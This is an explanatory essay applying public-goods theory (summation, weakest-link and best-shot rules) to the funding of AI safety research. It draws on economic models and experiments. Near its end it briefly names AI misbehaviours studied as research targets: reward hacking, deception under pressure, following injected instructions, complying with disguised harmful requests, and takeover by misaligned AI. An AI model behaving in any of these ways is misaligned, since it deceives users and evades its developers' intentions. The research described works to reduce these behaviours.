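# Does AI safety research need joint funding? Best-shot, summation and weakest-link public goods

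## Public goods and the three ways contributions combine

AI safety research studies how to make AI systems reliable and controllable. It includes alignment research, which aims to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend. AI companies, governments and charitable foundations all fund this work. One argument for pooling, in which several funders pay jointly for something that benefits them all, starts from the claim that AI safety is a public good. Economists have worked on the theory of public goods since the 1950s, but their recommendations depend on how separate contributions combine into the amount that everybody gets. That amount can depend on the total of all contributions, on only the smallest, or on only the largest, and the argument for joint funding is different for each.

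A good is public if one party's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude anyone else from using it. Street lighting is an example. Suppose ten households on a lane would each value a lamp at £30, and the lamp costs £100. Together they value it at £300, so it is worth buying, but no household values it enough to buy it alone. Each would also do better if the other nine paid, since the lamp lights the whole lane whoever pays for it. Benefiting from a good that others pay for, while contributing little or nothing, is called free riding, and if enough households do it, the lamp won't be bought.

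### Which parts of AI safety are public

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this definition to AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the paper in March 2025 with partners that include several Chinese institutions. It sorts goods by the two properties. A cross-border oil reserve has neither, so it is a private good. Satellite networks and academic journals are club goods because they serve many users at once but their owners can refuse access. Ocean fish stocks are open to all but can be used up. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease have both properties.

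Published safety knowledge is a public good, like the climate. Once a team publishes a way of testing a model for deceptive behaviour, any other developer can use it without leaving less for the team, and the team cannot take it back. Blomquist and colleagues accept that intellectual property can delay the spread of a technique, but they expect the knowledge to spread anyway because open-access preprints and open-source code have long been normal in the field.

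The resources that produce this knowledge are not public goods. Blomquist and colleagues class computing power, research funding and specialised talent as both exhaustible and excludable. A chip running one experiment cannot run another at the same time, and a researcher who joins one laboratory is unavailable to its rivals. Access to an advanced model is not a public good either, because the developer decides who gets it, even when one outside tester's use leaves plenty of capacity for others. A safety method that a company keeps to itself is also not yet a public good. States and firms may have reasons to withhold such methods, including that some safety work also makes systems more capable.

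So joint funding would buy private inputs to produce a public output, which gives each funder an incentive to free ride. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance as a way of regulating advanced AI, describes safety research as mostly intangible, with high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to parties who paid nothing. It infers that the market probably supplies too little exploratory research, and suggests that compulsory insurance might work as a forced joint venture to produce "what is essentially a public good". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same incentive, in which each actor gains when others invest in safety and would rather they bear the cost. Both sources argue from incentives, and neither estimates the size of the shortfall. The insurance study also leaves open how much of the research that AI safety will need is exploratory rather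 than incremental work, which a firm has more reason to fund itself.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is simply the sum of what people put in. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out two alternatives. Write x1, x2 and so on up to xn for the contributions of n parties, and X for the amount of the good that everyone then gets. The three rules are:

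- Summation: X = x1 + x2 + ... + xn
- Weakest-link: X = min(xi), the smallest contribution
- Best-shot: X = max(xi), the largest contribution

Hirshleifer's name for such a rule was "social composition function"; other writers speak of an "aggregation technology" or, more plainly, an aggregation rule.

His best-known illustration is a low-lying island called Anarchia. In Brooks's retelling in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each inhabitant builds a dike along his own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. An inhabitant who builds higher than that gains nothing from the extra height, because water that enters anywhere floods the whole island. Later writers added a convoy that crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship, and a chain bridge for which each member of a community supplies one link. Kovenock and Roberson, who trace the term "weakest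 link" to the island, apply the idea to a government that must defend many targets against terrorists who need to get through only once.

The best-shot rule fits situations in which one prize is overwhelmingly important to the community and any party might win it. The search for a vaccine is roughly like this. If five laboratories look for a formula and one finds an excellent one, people receive that one, and the four poorer candidates don't change the benefit.

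The same public good can follow any of the three rules, depending on how it works. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates this with a city's defences. If one wall protects the city and its strength depends on all the labour put into it, the defence is a summation good. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over at the lowest point, it is a weakest-link good. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it is a best-shot good. Varian was interested in computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators, and he adds that many real systems mix the three cases.

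He also separates the rule that combines the efforts into one quantity from the function that turns that quantity into a probability that the system holds. A funder who knew that AI safety research is best-shot, for example, would know whose effort counts but not how much protection that effort provides.

To see why the choice of rule matters, suppose three parties contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, and one of them then adds one more.

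| Contributions | Summation | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| 3, 5, 9 (smallest adds one) | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| 2, 6, 9 (middle adds one) | 17 | 2 | 9 |
| 2, 5, 10 (largest adds one) | 17 | 2 | 10 |

Under summation it makes no difference who adds the unit, but under the other two rules the middle party's extra effort benefits nobody. In experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot, as theory predicts.

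A "contribution" here means a separate effort, not a sum of money. Three foundations that each run a laboratory make three contributions, but if they fund one laboratory together, they make a single contribution whose size depends on their combined budget.

### Milder forms, and an objection

Few real cases are as stark as the table. Hirshleifer came back to this in a short correction to his article, after he noticed that he had drawn his weakest-link diagram wrongly. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, explains that the curves in the original figure implied that the islander with the lowest dike still gained something when a neighbour built higher. Under a strict minimum he gains nothing. The formula itself stood, and the mistaken figure came closer to describing cases that lie between summation and weakest-link. For those he gives a weighted sum:

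X = w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + wnxn

Here the contributions run from smallest to largest, and each w is the weight on the contribution beside it. The result is summation if every weight is 1, and weakest-link if the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Weights can also fall gradually. For example, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 give a total of 6.75. An extra unit from the smallest contributor then adds a full unit to the total, while one from the largest adds a quarter.

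Economists call goods of this kind weaker-link. In better-shot goods, the largest contribution counts most but the others still count. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, cover the whole range with one formula, which in its simplest version is X = (x1^ρ + ... + xn^ρ)^(1/ρ). The number ρ (rho) sets how contributions combine. At ρ = 1 the formula is ordinary summation, so contributions of 2, 5 and 9 give 16. At ρ = 2 they give about 10.5, and as ρ rises further the result approaches 9, the largest contribution. Below 1 the good is weaker-link, and as ρ falls without limit the result approaches 2, the smallest. A claim such as "safety is best-shot" can therefore be true to a degree, and a modest departure from the pure form may be enough to make the smaller contributors matter.

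Brooks's more basic complaint is that the island does not really illustrate the weakest-link rule, because a nervous islander can build a dike around his whole property, including the inland side. In Brooks's version, two people each own half of a square island. An owner who relies on his neighbour has two side-lengths of coast to protect. If he does not trust the neighbour, he can build three and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. The neighbour can then shelter behind the inland dike and needs only two, so separately they build five side-lengths where four would have enclosed the island. On this account, the gain from acting together is partly a saving in construction costs, and the two owners can end up with different amounts of protection.

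Brooks is right that the minimum rule holds only where nobody can isolate themselves. Whether that condition holds for AI is a question of fact. If a country can shield itself, at a tolerable cost, from a dangerous system built carelessly elsewhere, the least careful developer does not set the level of safety for everyone.

### Research and practice

The phrase "AI safety" covers two activities that may well follow different rules. Safety research produces knowledge. Safety practice is what a developer does with its own systems, such as applying safety methods, running tests and delaying releases. A published method is available to every developer, but each must still decide whether to use it. Using it usually means spending money, accepting delay or losing performance, a burden known as the alignment tax.

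*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares alignment techniques by how each could fail, illustrates the gap between having safety knowledge and using it. The two proposals with the fewest failure modes are Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own, and iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers train each new model to imitate the slower, more careful work of several copies of its predecessor. Both carry a high alignment tax, and according to the paper, private frontier laboratories will probably not accept it for fear of falling behind. That is a forecast about incentives, and the comparison of techniques is itself only "on paper".

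Practice can also lapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a 2023 executive order that required companies building powerful models in the United States to share safety details with the government. President Trump later rescinded the order, which ended the duty to report but left any research published in the meantime available to everyone.

Suppose three developers do research worth 2, 5 and 9 and publish all of it. If research is best-shot, each now has access to knowledge worth 9. Two of them apply it thoroughly, at a level of 8, while the third applies it at a level of 1. If a failure in any one developer's system would harm the whole world, practice is weakest-link and the world's protection is 1. Better research would not raise it unless the new methods were cheap enough that the third developer adopted them. People who looked only at the research or only at the practice could therefore conclude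 that one good laboratory is enough or that everything depends on the laggard, and each be right about the part they looked at.

### A first attempt at sorting

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum reviewed collective action on AI. Their summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* lists several factors that make cooperation harder or easier, including how far a good depends on a single actor's efforts or on some combination of different actors' efforts.

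Blomquist and colleagues go further and assign parts of AI safety to the three rules. They place the joint development of standards for assessing safety under "aggregate efforts", their label for summation. They compare this to the control of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, which needed both the countries that produced them and those that used them. They place basic safeguards and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI under the weakest link. Their model is disease surveillance, since an outbreak in one place can cross any border. They place breakthroughs under the single best shot, including formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification, and techniques that keep a system reliable under unfamiliar conditions. The paper recommends pursuing these breakthroughs by concentrating resources on the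 key technical problems while making sure that the solutions can reach everyone.

The division is plausible and fits the distinction between research and practice fairly well, since the breakthroughs are research and the safeguards in each country are practice. But it is a proposal, worded tentatively throughout ("could", "might", "suggests"), and the paper doesn't test whether any of the items behaves as its rule implies. The entry on standards is the least convincing. Blomquist and colleagues want broad participation there partly to prevent "regulatory flight", in which developers move to wherever the rules are lightest. If that is the danger, the least strict jurisdiction matters more than the others, and the good is closer to weaker-link than to a plain sum. Writing a standard and getting everyone to follow it may be different goods. The paper also warns that calling safety a global public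 good could dilute the responsibility of the leading developers.

Of the three rules, best-shot most directly challenges the argument for joint funding. Under this rule only the largest effort counts, so a dozen states that each run a modest research programme add nothing to what the biggest programme already provides for all of them. If safety is a best-shot good, broad cost-sharing may be unnecessary.

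## Who pays and how much under each rule

Under the best-shot rule, broad cost-sharing is unnecessary only if the largest contributor, acting alone, would spend enough for everyone. How much it would spend depends on who benefits and by how much. A worked example with three countries can isolate the effect of the rule by keeping each country's benefits and costs the same while changing the rule.

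### Three countries under summation

Countries A, B and C share one level of safety, X. Each gets a benefit of 2v√X, where v measures how much the country has at stake: 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Each unit a country contributes costs it 1. Because of the square root, each further unit of safety is worth less than the one before. The first is worth 6 to A, and the ninth about 1.03.

A country that had to provide its own safety would buy more until the marginal benefit fell to the cost of 1 per unit. At level X, the marginal benefit is v/√X, which equals 1 when X = v², so A would buy 9 units, B would buy 4 and C would buy 1. The three countries' combined marginal benefit is (3 + 2 + 1)/√X, which equals 1 when X = 36. Economists call this level efficient because it maximizes total benefit minus cost. At 36 units, the joint benefit is 72 and the cost is 36.

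Under summation, A contributes 9 and the others contribute nothing. B would pay for safety only up to 4 units and C only up to 1, and A's contribution already gives them 9 for free. A has no reason to buy a tenth unit. No country can gain by changing only its own contribution, so this is an equilibrium, and it is the only one. A has the most at stake, but after paying it keeps 18 − 9 = 9, less than B's 12. C keeps 6.

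### One provider under best-shot

Under best-shot, the efficient level is again 36, but a single country has to provide all of it, because a second effort would add cost without adding safety. With equal costs, it doesn't matter which country provides it.

If the countries act separately, one possible outcome is that A provides 9 units and the others free ride, as under summation. Another is that B provides 4 and A provides nothing. A then gets a benefit of 12 for free, whereas building 9 units itself would leave it with 18 − 9 = 9, so it stays out. This outcome could not last under summation, because A would add 5 units to B's 4 and keep 18 − 5 = 13. Under best-shot, A can't top up B's units, because anything it builds below 4 adds no benefit and reaching 9 costs the full 9.

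C cannot be the provider in the same way. It would supply 1 unit, from which A would get only 6, so A would rather build its own. Cornes and Hartley prove more generally that in every best-shot equilibrium exactly one party contributes, and it supplies the amount it would choose if it were alone. That amount must be large enough to stop everyone else from building their own. In the three-country example, a country is content to free ride once another supplies a quarter of what it would have bought itself. For A that means 2.25 units, so B's 4 units are enough but C's 1 unit is not.

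The table gives each country's benefit after costs in these two equilibria and at the efficient level, with the weakest-link outcomes added for comparison.

| Outcome | X | Total cost | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A provides alone (summation or best-shot) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 27 |
| B provides alone (best-shot) | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Efficient level, A pays for everything | 36 | 36 | 0 | 24 | 12 | 36 |
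| Weakest-link, best equilibrium | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Weakest-link, efficient level, no compensation | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

A and B would each prefer that the other provide safety, so each has a reason to wait. If both wait, nobody has any safety, and if both provide it, B's 4 units are wasted.

The best-shot rule determines who should do the work but not who should pay for it. A provider that funds its own work weighs the cost only against its own benefit. Even in the better equilibrium of the example, A spends only 9, a quarter of the efficient 36.

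If A moved from 9 to 36 at its own expense, its net benefit would fall from 9 to 0, while B would gain 12 and C would gain 6. Their combined gain of 18 exceeds A's loss of 9, so a deal can leave all three better off. A will refuse unless B and C pay at least 9 between them, and they will not pay more than 18. If B pays 9, C pays 4 and A pays the remaining 23, B ends up with 15, C with 8 and A with 13, all more than before.

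Splitting the cost in proportion to the stakes works less well here, though it sounds fairer. A would pay 18, B 12 and C 6. The whole gain would go to A, leaving B with 12 and C with 6, the same as they already get by free riding, so neither would have a reason to sign. One party can also free ride on another's contribution to A. If B alone gave A 10 to move to 36, B would end up with 14 instead of 12, and C would gain 6 without paying.

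The shortfall depends on how unevenly the stakes are spread. If v were 5 for A and 0.5 for each of the others, the efficient level would still be 36, but A alone would provide 25. The claim that one well-funded effort will suffice without outside money therefore depends on both the best-shot rule and the provider having a large share of the benefit.

Cornes and Hartley give a case in which a player who expects to provide the public good does better by giving money to the free rider. Two players each have an income of 8, and a player's payoff is its private spending multiplied by the amount of the public good. The provider spends 4 on the good and gets 4 × 4 = 16, while the free rider gets 8 × 4 = 32. Suppose the provider instead gives 4 of its income to the other player before the game starts. The incomes are now 4 and 12, and this settles who provides, because in the only equilibrium the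 richer player provides 6. The giver gets 4 × 6 = 24 and the recipient gets 6 × 6 = 36, so both gain.

An unconditional gift works in their model because a richer player wants more of the public good. In the three-country example, a country's wealth doesn't affect how much safety it wants, so A would keep an unconditional gift instead of spending it on safety. B and C would have to tie their payment to what A spends.

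### Matching under weakest-link

Under the weakest-link rule, each country matches the smallest of the other contributions, up to the amount it would buy for itself. Country C would contribute at most 1, so no country contributes more than 1, and there is an equilibrium at every level from 0 to 1 where all countries contribute the same amount. Zero is an equilibrium because a country that contributes alone achieves nothing.

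The efficient level is also lower than before, at X = 4. Raising X by one unit now costs 3 instead of 1, because all three countries must contribute another unit, and the joint marginal benefit of safety, 6/√X, falls to 3 at X = 4. Compared with the best equilibrium, X = 1, this level leaves A better off by 3 and B by 1, but C worse off by 1. C will agree only if the others pay it at least 1 on condition that it contributes 4, which A could afford by itself. At X = 9, the level A would like best, C would have a net loss of 3, and the joint net benefit would fall from 12 to 9, the same as at X = 1.

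Best-shot and weakest-link goods both need payments between countries. Under best-shot, the money should go to the country that does the most, and under weakest-link, to the country that would otherwise do the least.

Unequal stakes cause the shortfall under weakest-link, but not under summation. Suppose the three countries had equal stakes of 2 each, which leaves the total unchanged. Under weakest-link, each would be willing to match the others up to the efficient level of 4, so no payments would be necessary. Under summation, the countries would provide 4 units in total where 36 are efficient, a larger shortfall than with unequal stakes. Varian proves this contrast for any number of identical parties. The best weakest-link equilibrium is always efficient, whereas under summation the total provided stays the same as the number of parties grows, while the efficient amount keeps rising.

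### Benefit, cost and the order of moves

In the example each unit costs every country the same, so the outcome depends only on the stakes. Varian also lets costs differ. In his model a party's payoff is the value it places on a working system, multiplied by the probability that the system works, minus the cost of its own effort. The outcome depends on the ratio of each party's benefit to its cost per unit of effort. Under summation, the party with the highest ratio sets the level of reliability and everyone else free rides on it, while under weakest-link the party with the lowest ratio sets the level.

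The party with the highest ratio may not be the one that should do the work. If B could produce a unit of safety for 0.8 while A still needed 1, B's ratio would be 2/0.8 = 2.5 against A's 3. Under summation, A would then do everything, although B could do it more cheaply. It would be more efficient for B to do all the work with money from the others. In research, too, the party that cares most about the result may not be the one that can produce it at the lowest cost.

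Varian also finds that when parties' costs vary at random, reliability improves under summation as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with very low costs. Under weakest-link, reliability gets worse, because a larger group is also more likely to include somebody with very high costs. Adding AI developers would therefore improve safety under summation and reduce it under weakest-link.

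Varian treats best-shot as equivalent to summation and says that only the party with the highest ratio will contribute. This is true of the equilibrium in which A provides 9, but he overlooks the one in which B provides 4 and A provides nothing.

Varian does find something similar when the parties move in turn. If A can commit first to contributing nothing, B's best reply is to provide 4. A keeps 12 instead of 9, and safety falls from 9 to 4, even under summation. If B moves first and contributes nothing, A provides 9. Varian therefore advises anyone who wants the highest level of security to make the party with the lower ratio move first. This advice matters only when the ratios are fairly close. If C were the only other country, A would get 6 by holding back and 9 by providing, so it would have no reason to hold back.

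Under the weakest-link rule, contributing in turn eliminates the poor equilibria and leaves only the best one. The first party knows that the others will match its contribution up to the level the most reluctant party accepts, so it has no reason to contribute less than that.

A regulator could also use liability to change the incentives. Varian shows that under summation, the party with the lowest cost of effort chooses the efficient level if it faces a fine equal to the loss that a failure would impose on the others. Under weakest-link, making parties pay for failures regardless of how careful they were does not achieve this in general. A negligence rule can, because a court sets a standard of due care and only a party that falls short of it pays. Meeting the standard is still only one equilibrium among several, but the standard helps by giving everyone the same level to aim at.

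### Weaker-link and better-shot goods

These results come from the pure rules. Cornes and Hartley's formula extends them to the milder forms. In the formula, ρ = 1 gives summation, values below 1 give weaker-link goods, and values above 1 give better-shot goods.

Below ρ = 1, no one free rides completely. At ρ = 0.5, for example, A contributes 9, B contributes 4 and C contributes 1. Each supplies what it would supply alone, because the others' contributions don't reduce the value of its own. These amounts still fall far short of the efficient level, which is 36 from each.

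Cornes and Hartley find a single equilibrium for every value of ρ below 1, under ordinary assumptions about preferences. The pure weakest-link case has many equilibria, and one way to choose among them is to follow the single equilibrium as ρ falls. Hirshleifer had suggested that the parties would naturally settle on the best of these equilibria. For identical players, Cornes and Hartley's method gives a lower level than the best equilibrium, unless players spend their whole income on the good, and the level falls as the number of players grows. If each player has an income of 12 and would like a common level of 6, one of their formulas gives a level of 3 for three players and 1 for eleven. In the three-country example, the same method gives about 0.3, while the best equilibrium is 1. The level is low because, when all contributions are nearly equal, an extra unit from one of three countries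 raises it by only about a third of a unit.

Above ρ = 1, there can again be several equilibria, as under best-shot. Cornes and Hartley solve a family of such cases and find that once ρ is high enough, the equilibria are the same as those of pure best-shot, apart from borderline cases. In the three-country example, this already happens at ρ = 2. If A provides 9 and B adds 4, safety rises from 9 to about 9.85, which is worth about 0.55 to B but costs it 4. In the same family, for every equilibrium in which several parties contribute, there is another in which only some of them do and more of the good is produced.

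Arce and Sandler (2001) find a somewhat better result for the smaller contributor in *Transnational public goods*. In their model, two countries each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. The table shows what each country has left after costs in two of their cases, with the larger contributor first.

| Contributions | Weaker-link | Better-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
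| 1 and 0 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 |
| 2 and 0 | −0.5 and 3.5 | 3 and 7 |
| 2 and 1 | 2.5 and 4.5 | 5 and 7 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 6 and 6 |

In the weaker-link case, both countries would do fairly well if each contributed 2 units. But either can get a payoff of 4.5 by cutting back to 1 unit, and the other then does best to contribute nothing, which gives it 3 instead of 2.5. They end up contributing 1 and 0. In a second weaker-link case, where the benefits of extra units fall off more slowly, contributing 2 units each is one of seven equilibria. So a weaker-link good can still suffer from ordinary free riding, depending on how quickly its returns diminish.

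In the better-shot case, contributions of 2 and 0 are an equilibrium, and so are contributions of 2 and 1. The smaller contributor gets 7 in both, while the larger one gets 3 if the other contributes nothing and 5 if the other contributes 1. Arce and Sandler call it easy riding when someone contributes something, but less than the others. Their real-world example is the polio vaccine, where Salk's and Sabin's versions were both useful and the second-best effort still brought benefits.

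They then propose an institution that privately tells each country how much to contribute, choosing 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2 and 2 with equal probability. In the weaker-link case, this raises each country's expected payoff to 3.67, compared with at most 3 from free riding under the ordinary equilibrium. Neither country gains by disobeying, so the arrangement needs no enforcement. However, a country told to contribute 2 can expect the same payoff, 3.25, whether it obeys, contributes 1 or contributes nothing.

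With three countries and a better-shot good, Arce and Sandler find that the joint payoff is highest, at 22, when two countries contribute 2 each and the third contributes nothing. If all three contribute fully, the total is 21. They conclude that goods of this kind suit a small club and do not need every country to contribute. The country outside the club gets 10 while each member gets 6, and a member could gain by cutting its contribution to 1, so the club still has a free-rider problem. The figures are illustrative and do not show which real goods behave this way.

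### What people do in the laboratory

The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium people reach, particularly under weakest-link. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published the best-known test in 1990, which Crawford describes in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991). Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other, and after each round they learned only the group's lowest effort. A subject earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort, minus $0.10 times their own. Each subject therefore earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned $0.10.

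Everyone did best if everyone chose 7, so the subjects had no conflict of interest. Their first choices still varied widely, and within ten rounds 72% of subjects had fallen to the lowest effort. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7 at once and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, 84% fell to the lowest level within five rounds, even though nearly all of them had just been choosing 7.

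Crawford attributes the collapse to uncertainty about what the other subjects would do. This uncertainty grows quickly with the number of players. Suppose a subject thinks that everyone else will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 earns more on average than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. With one other player, the subject needs to be just over 50% sure that player will choose 7. With 14 others who decide independently, the subject must be about 95% sure of each of them.

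The results for small groups fit this. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of the experiments that followed, notes that pairs who played together repeatedly reached the efficient outcome, whereas players whose partners changed at random did not. Several other teams found the same collapse in groups of 6 to 14. Others got better results by making the best outcome more rewarding, lowering the cost of effort or, in two-player games, letting both players send messages. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The experiments show that failure is avoidable, but they can't establish whether it is rare outside the laboratory, because that depends on how often real situations have these helpful features.

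These experiments are also a favourable test in one respect, because payoffs were equal and so no subject was in the position of country C, which loses from the efficient level unless somebody pays it.

Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, compared the weakest-link and summation rules directly. They put students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. The first ten tokens a student contributed cost €0.10 each, and the next ten cost €0.50 each. Every token contributed earned each group member €0.05, but if the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold was 15 tokens from each member in the weakest-link groups and 150 tokens in total in the summation groups. Some groups knew the exact threshold, while others knew only that it lay in a narrow range (14 to 16 tokens each, or 140 to 160 in total) or a wide one (10 to 20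 each, or 100 to 200 in total). Members could make non-binding pledges before contributing.

| Threshold | Weakest-link: average chance of success | Summation: average chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 90% | 60% |
| Narrow range | 46% | 74% |
| Wide range | 15% | 50% |

With a known threshold, weakest-link groups did better than summation groups. Each member knew what to contribute and knew that nobody could make up for a shortfall. With an uncertain threshold they did far worse, although average contributions hardly changed. With the wide range, 5% of students in the weakest-link groups contributed nothing and 17% contributed fewer than 15 tokens. If one person in twenty contributes nothing, a random group of ten has about a 40% chance of including one. In the experiment, 40% of the groups had no chance of success because at least one member had contributed too little.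 Under summation, more generous members could partly make up for the others.

The equilibria suggest the reverse. For the wide range, Carlsson and colleagues calculate that cooperation can be an equilibrium under weakest-link, but under summation the only symmetric equilibrium is to contribute nothing. Such theory is better at showing what groups could sustain than at predicting what they will do when members doubt each other. If nobody knows how much care is enough to prevent a disaster, a weakest-link good looks much more fragile than the equilibria imply.

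Pledges helped weakest-link groups much more when people knew what to promise. With a known threshold, the success rate rose from 30% in an earlier round without pledges to 90% with them, while with the wide range it rose from 2% to 15%.

The weakest-link result is firmer than the summation result. Each condition had only eight to ten groups, and earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, with a similar design, found that uncertainty also cut success under summation, from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that their subjects kept more closely to their pledges, but they cannot fully explain the difference in results.

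They did not run best-shot groups, but Harrison and Hirshleifer did. Their experiment confirmed the ranking, with the most free riding under best-shot, but the result depended on the order of play. Subjects' behaviour strongly matched the theory under all three rules when they moved in turn, but they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal when they chose simultaneously, in sealed bids. This makes sense for best-shot, where it is hard to know whether somebody else will provide the good. A player who sees that another has already provided it can safely stay out, and one who sees that nobody has provided it knows that waiting will not help. Governments and companies that set their research budgets at the same time, and partly in secret, are in a position closer to that of the sealed bidders.

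## The case that one well-funded effort is enough

People who think one well-funded effort is enough treat safety research as a best-shot good. Once somebody discovers a working safety method, other developers can copy it at little cost, so dividing money among many smaller programmes wastes most of it.

Some discoveries may also need a minimum amount of work in one place. Suppose a method takes 60 units of work to find. Three laboratories that each do 30 units without sharing results find nothing, although they have done 90 in total. One laboratory that does 60 finds the method, and the other two can use it once that laboratory publishes.

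This would still be a reason for joint funding if no single party were able and willing to pay for the 60 units alone.

### Access to frontier models

Alignment research may need the most capable models, which only a few developers have. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the argument for this need but opposes the policy that people use it to defend. That policy is to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.

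They give two reasons why alignment research may depend on progress at the frontier. First, researchers need powerful systems to study, because it is often hard to tell whether a result from a weak model will hold for a much stronger one. Second, powerful systems can do some of the research. OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align stronger systems. Google DeepMind's safety plan also relies on future AI to improve human oversight or replace it.

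Both reasons concern how capable the models are, and don't by themselves show that only a few developers can do the research. That is true of some experiments, because outsiders can pay to use a finished commercial model but usually can't retrain it or examine an unfinished version. For many other experiments, a small model that anyone can download is enough.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that frontier models may help safety research, but argue that racing to build them makes that research less effective. If a developer moves through each level of capability twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the models at that level before stronger ones replace them, so they would need to work twice as fast to learn as much. Competition also gives developers a reason to move staff and computing power away from safety. Much safety research consists of testing whether a system is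 too dangerous to develop further, and a warning is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

They also point out that alignment would deal with only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they list, a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are deliberate misuse, a preventive war between states, a cascade of social disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems.

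The reply is strong against a provider that has to race to stay at the frontier, but weaker against one with a comfortable lead, which could slow down when its tests gave bad results. The calculation about time also assumes that safety research continues at the same pace, whereas better AI might speed it up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competing developers to put much of the extra labour from better AI into capabilities instead, so their answer again depends on how close the rivals are.

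### A party that gains enough to pay alone

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason to expect a single party to pay for a public good. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that a small group may get a public good without any agreement because individual members find the good attractive enough. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay for the good alone.

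Suppose a safety method costs $2 billion to develop and would save one large AI company $3 billion in accidents and lost customers. The company would pay for it, even if its rivals gain another $20 billion and contribute nothing. But if the method cost $4 billion, the company would refuse, and nobody would develop a method worth $23 billion in total.

Where spending can vary, a lone provider usually pays for some research but not enough. Country A, for example, provided a quarter of the efficient amount. Olson also expected this, and used it to explain why large countries seem to bear a disproportionate share of the costs of the United Nations and NATO, while both organisations continually complain of too little money. He added that institutional arrangements can lead to a different outcome.

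Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea to great powers. A state might enforce AI safety standards mainly for its own benefit, and keep its technological lead, while other countries still benefited. But they warn that great powers acting separately could intensify the race between them and so reduce the benefit.

If no single developer would gain enough from the research to fund it alone, two or three together might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that such a subgroup has a collective action problem of its own. Its members may also resent the many outsiders who benefit without paying.

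Olson also distinguished between goods that a group's members are happy to share and goods they compete over. Firms that lobby for a tax cut welcome every ally, because one firm's tax cut takes nothing from another. When the same firms try to keep prices high, they compete for a limited number of sales. AI companies face both situations. A method that prevents a worldwide disaster benefits all of them, but a method that makes a chatbot more reliable also wins customers, so the company that found it loses an advantage by sharing it with rivals. A company may therefore be most willing to pay alone for the research it least wants to share.

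### Anthropic's automated researchers

The supply of human researchers currently limits how fast alignment research can move. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting directions than people to work on them. If AI agents can do the work, a developer can turn computing power into research, and the developer with the most computing power could run by far the largest effort.

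The AI company Anthropic published a direct test of such agents in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models that anyone can download. For each kind, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU (the kind of chip used for AI), and submitted it for scoring. The agents could read one another's results, but they were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions.

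Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect score. If a model starts at 0.4 and training raises it to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall result was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method got no credit if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

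| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap that the best method closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
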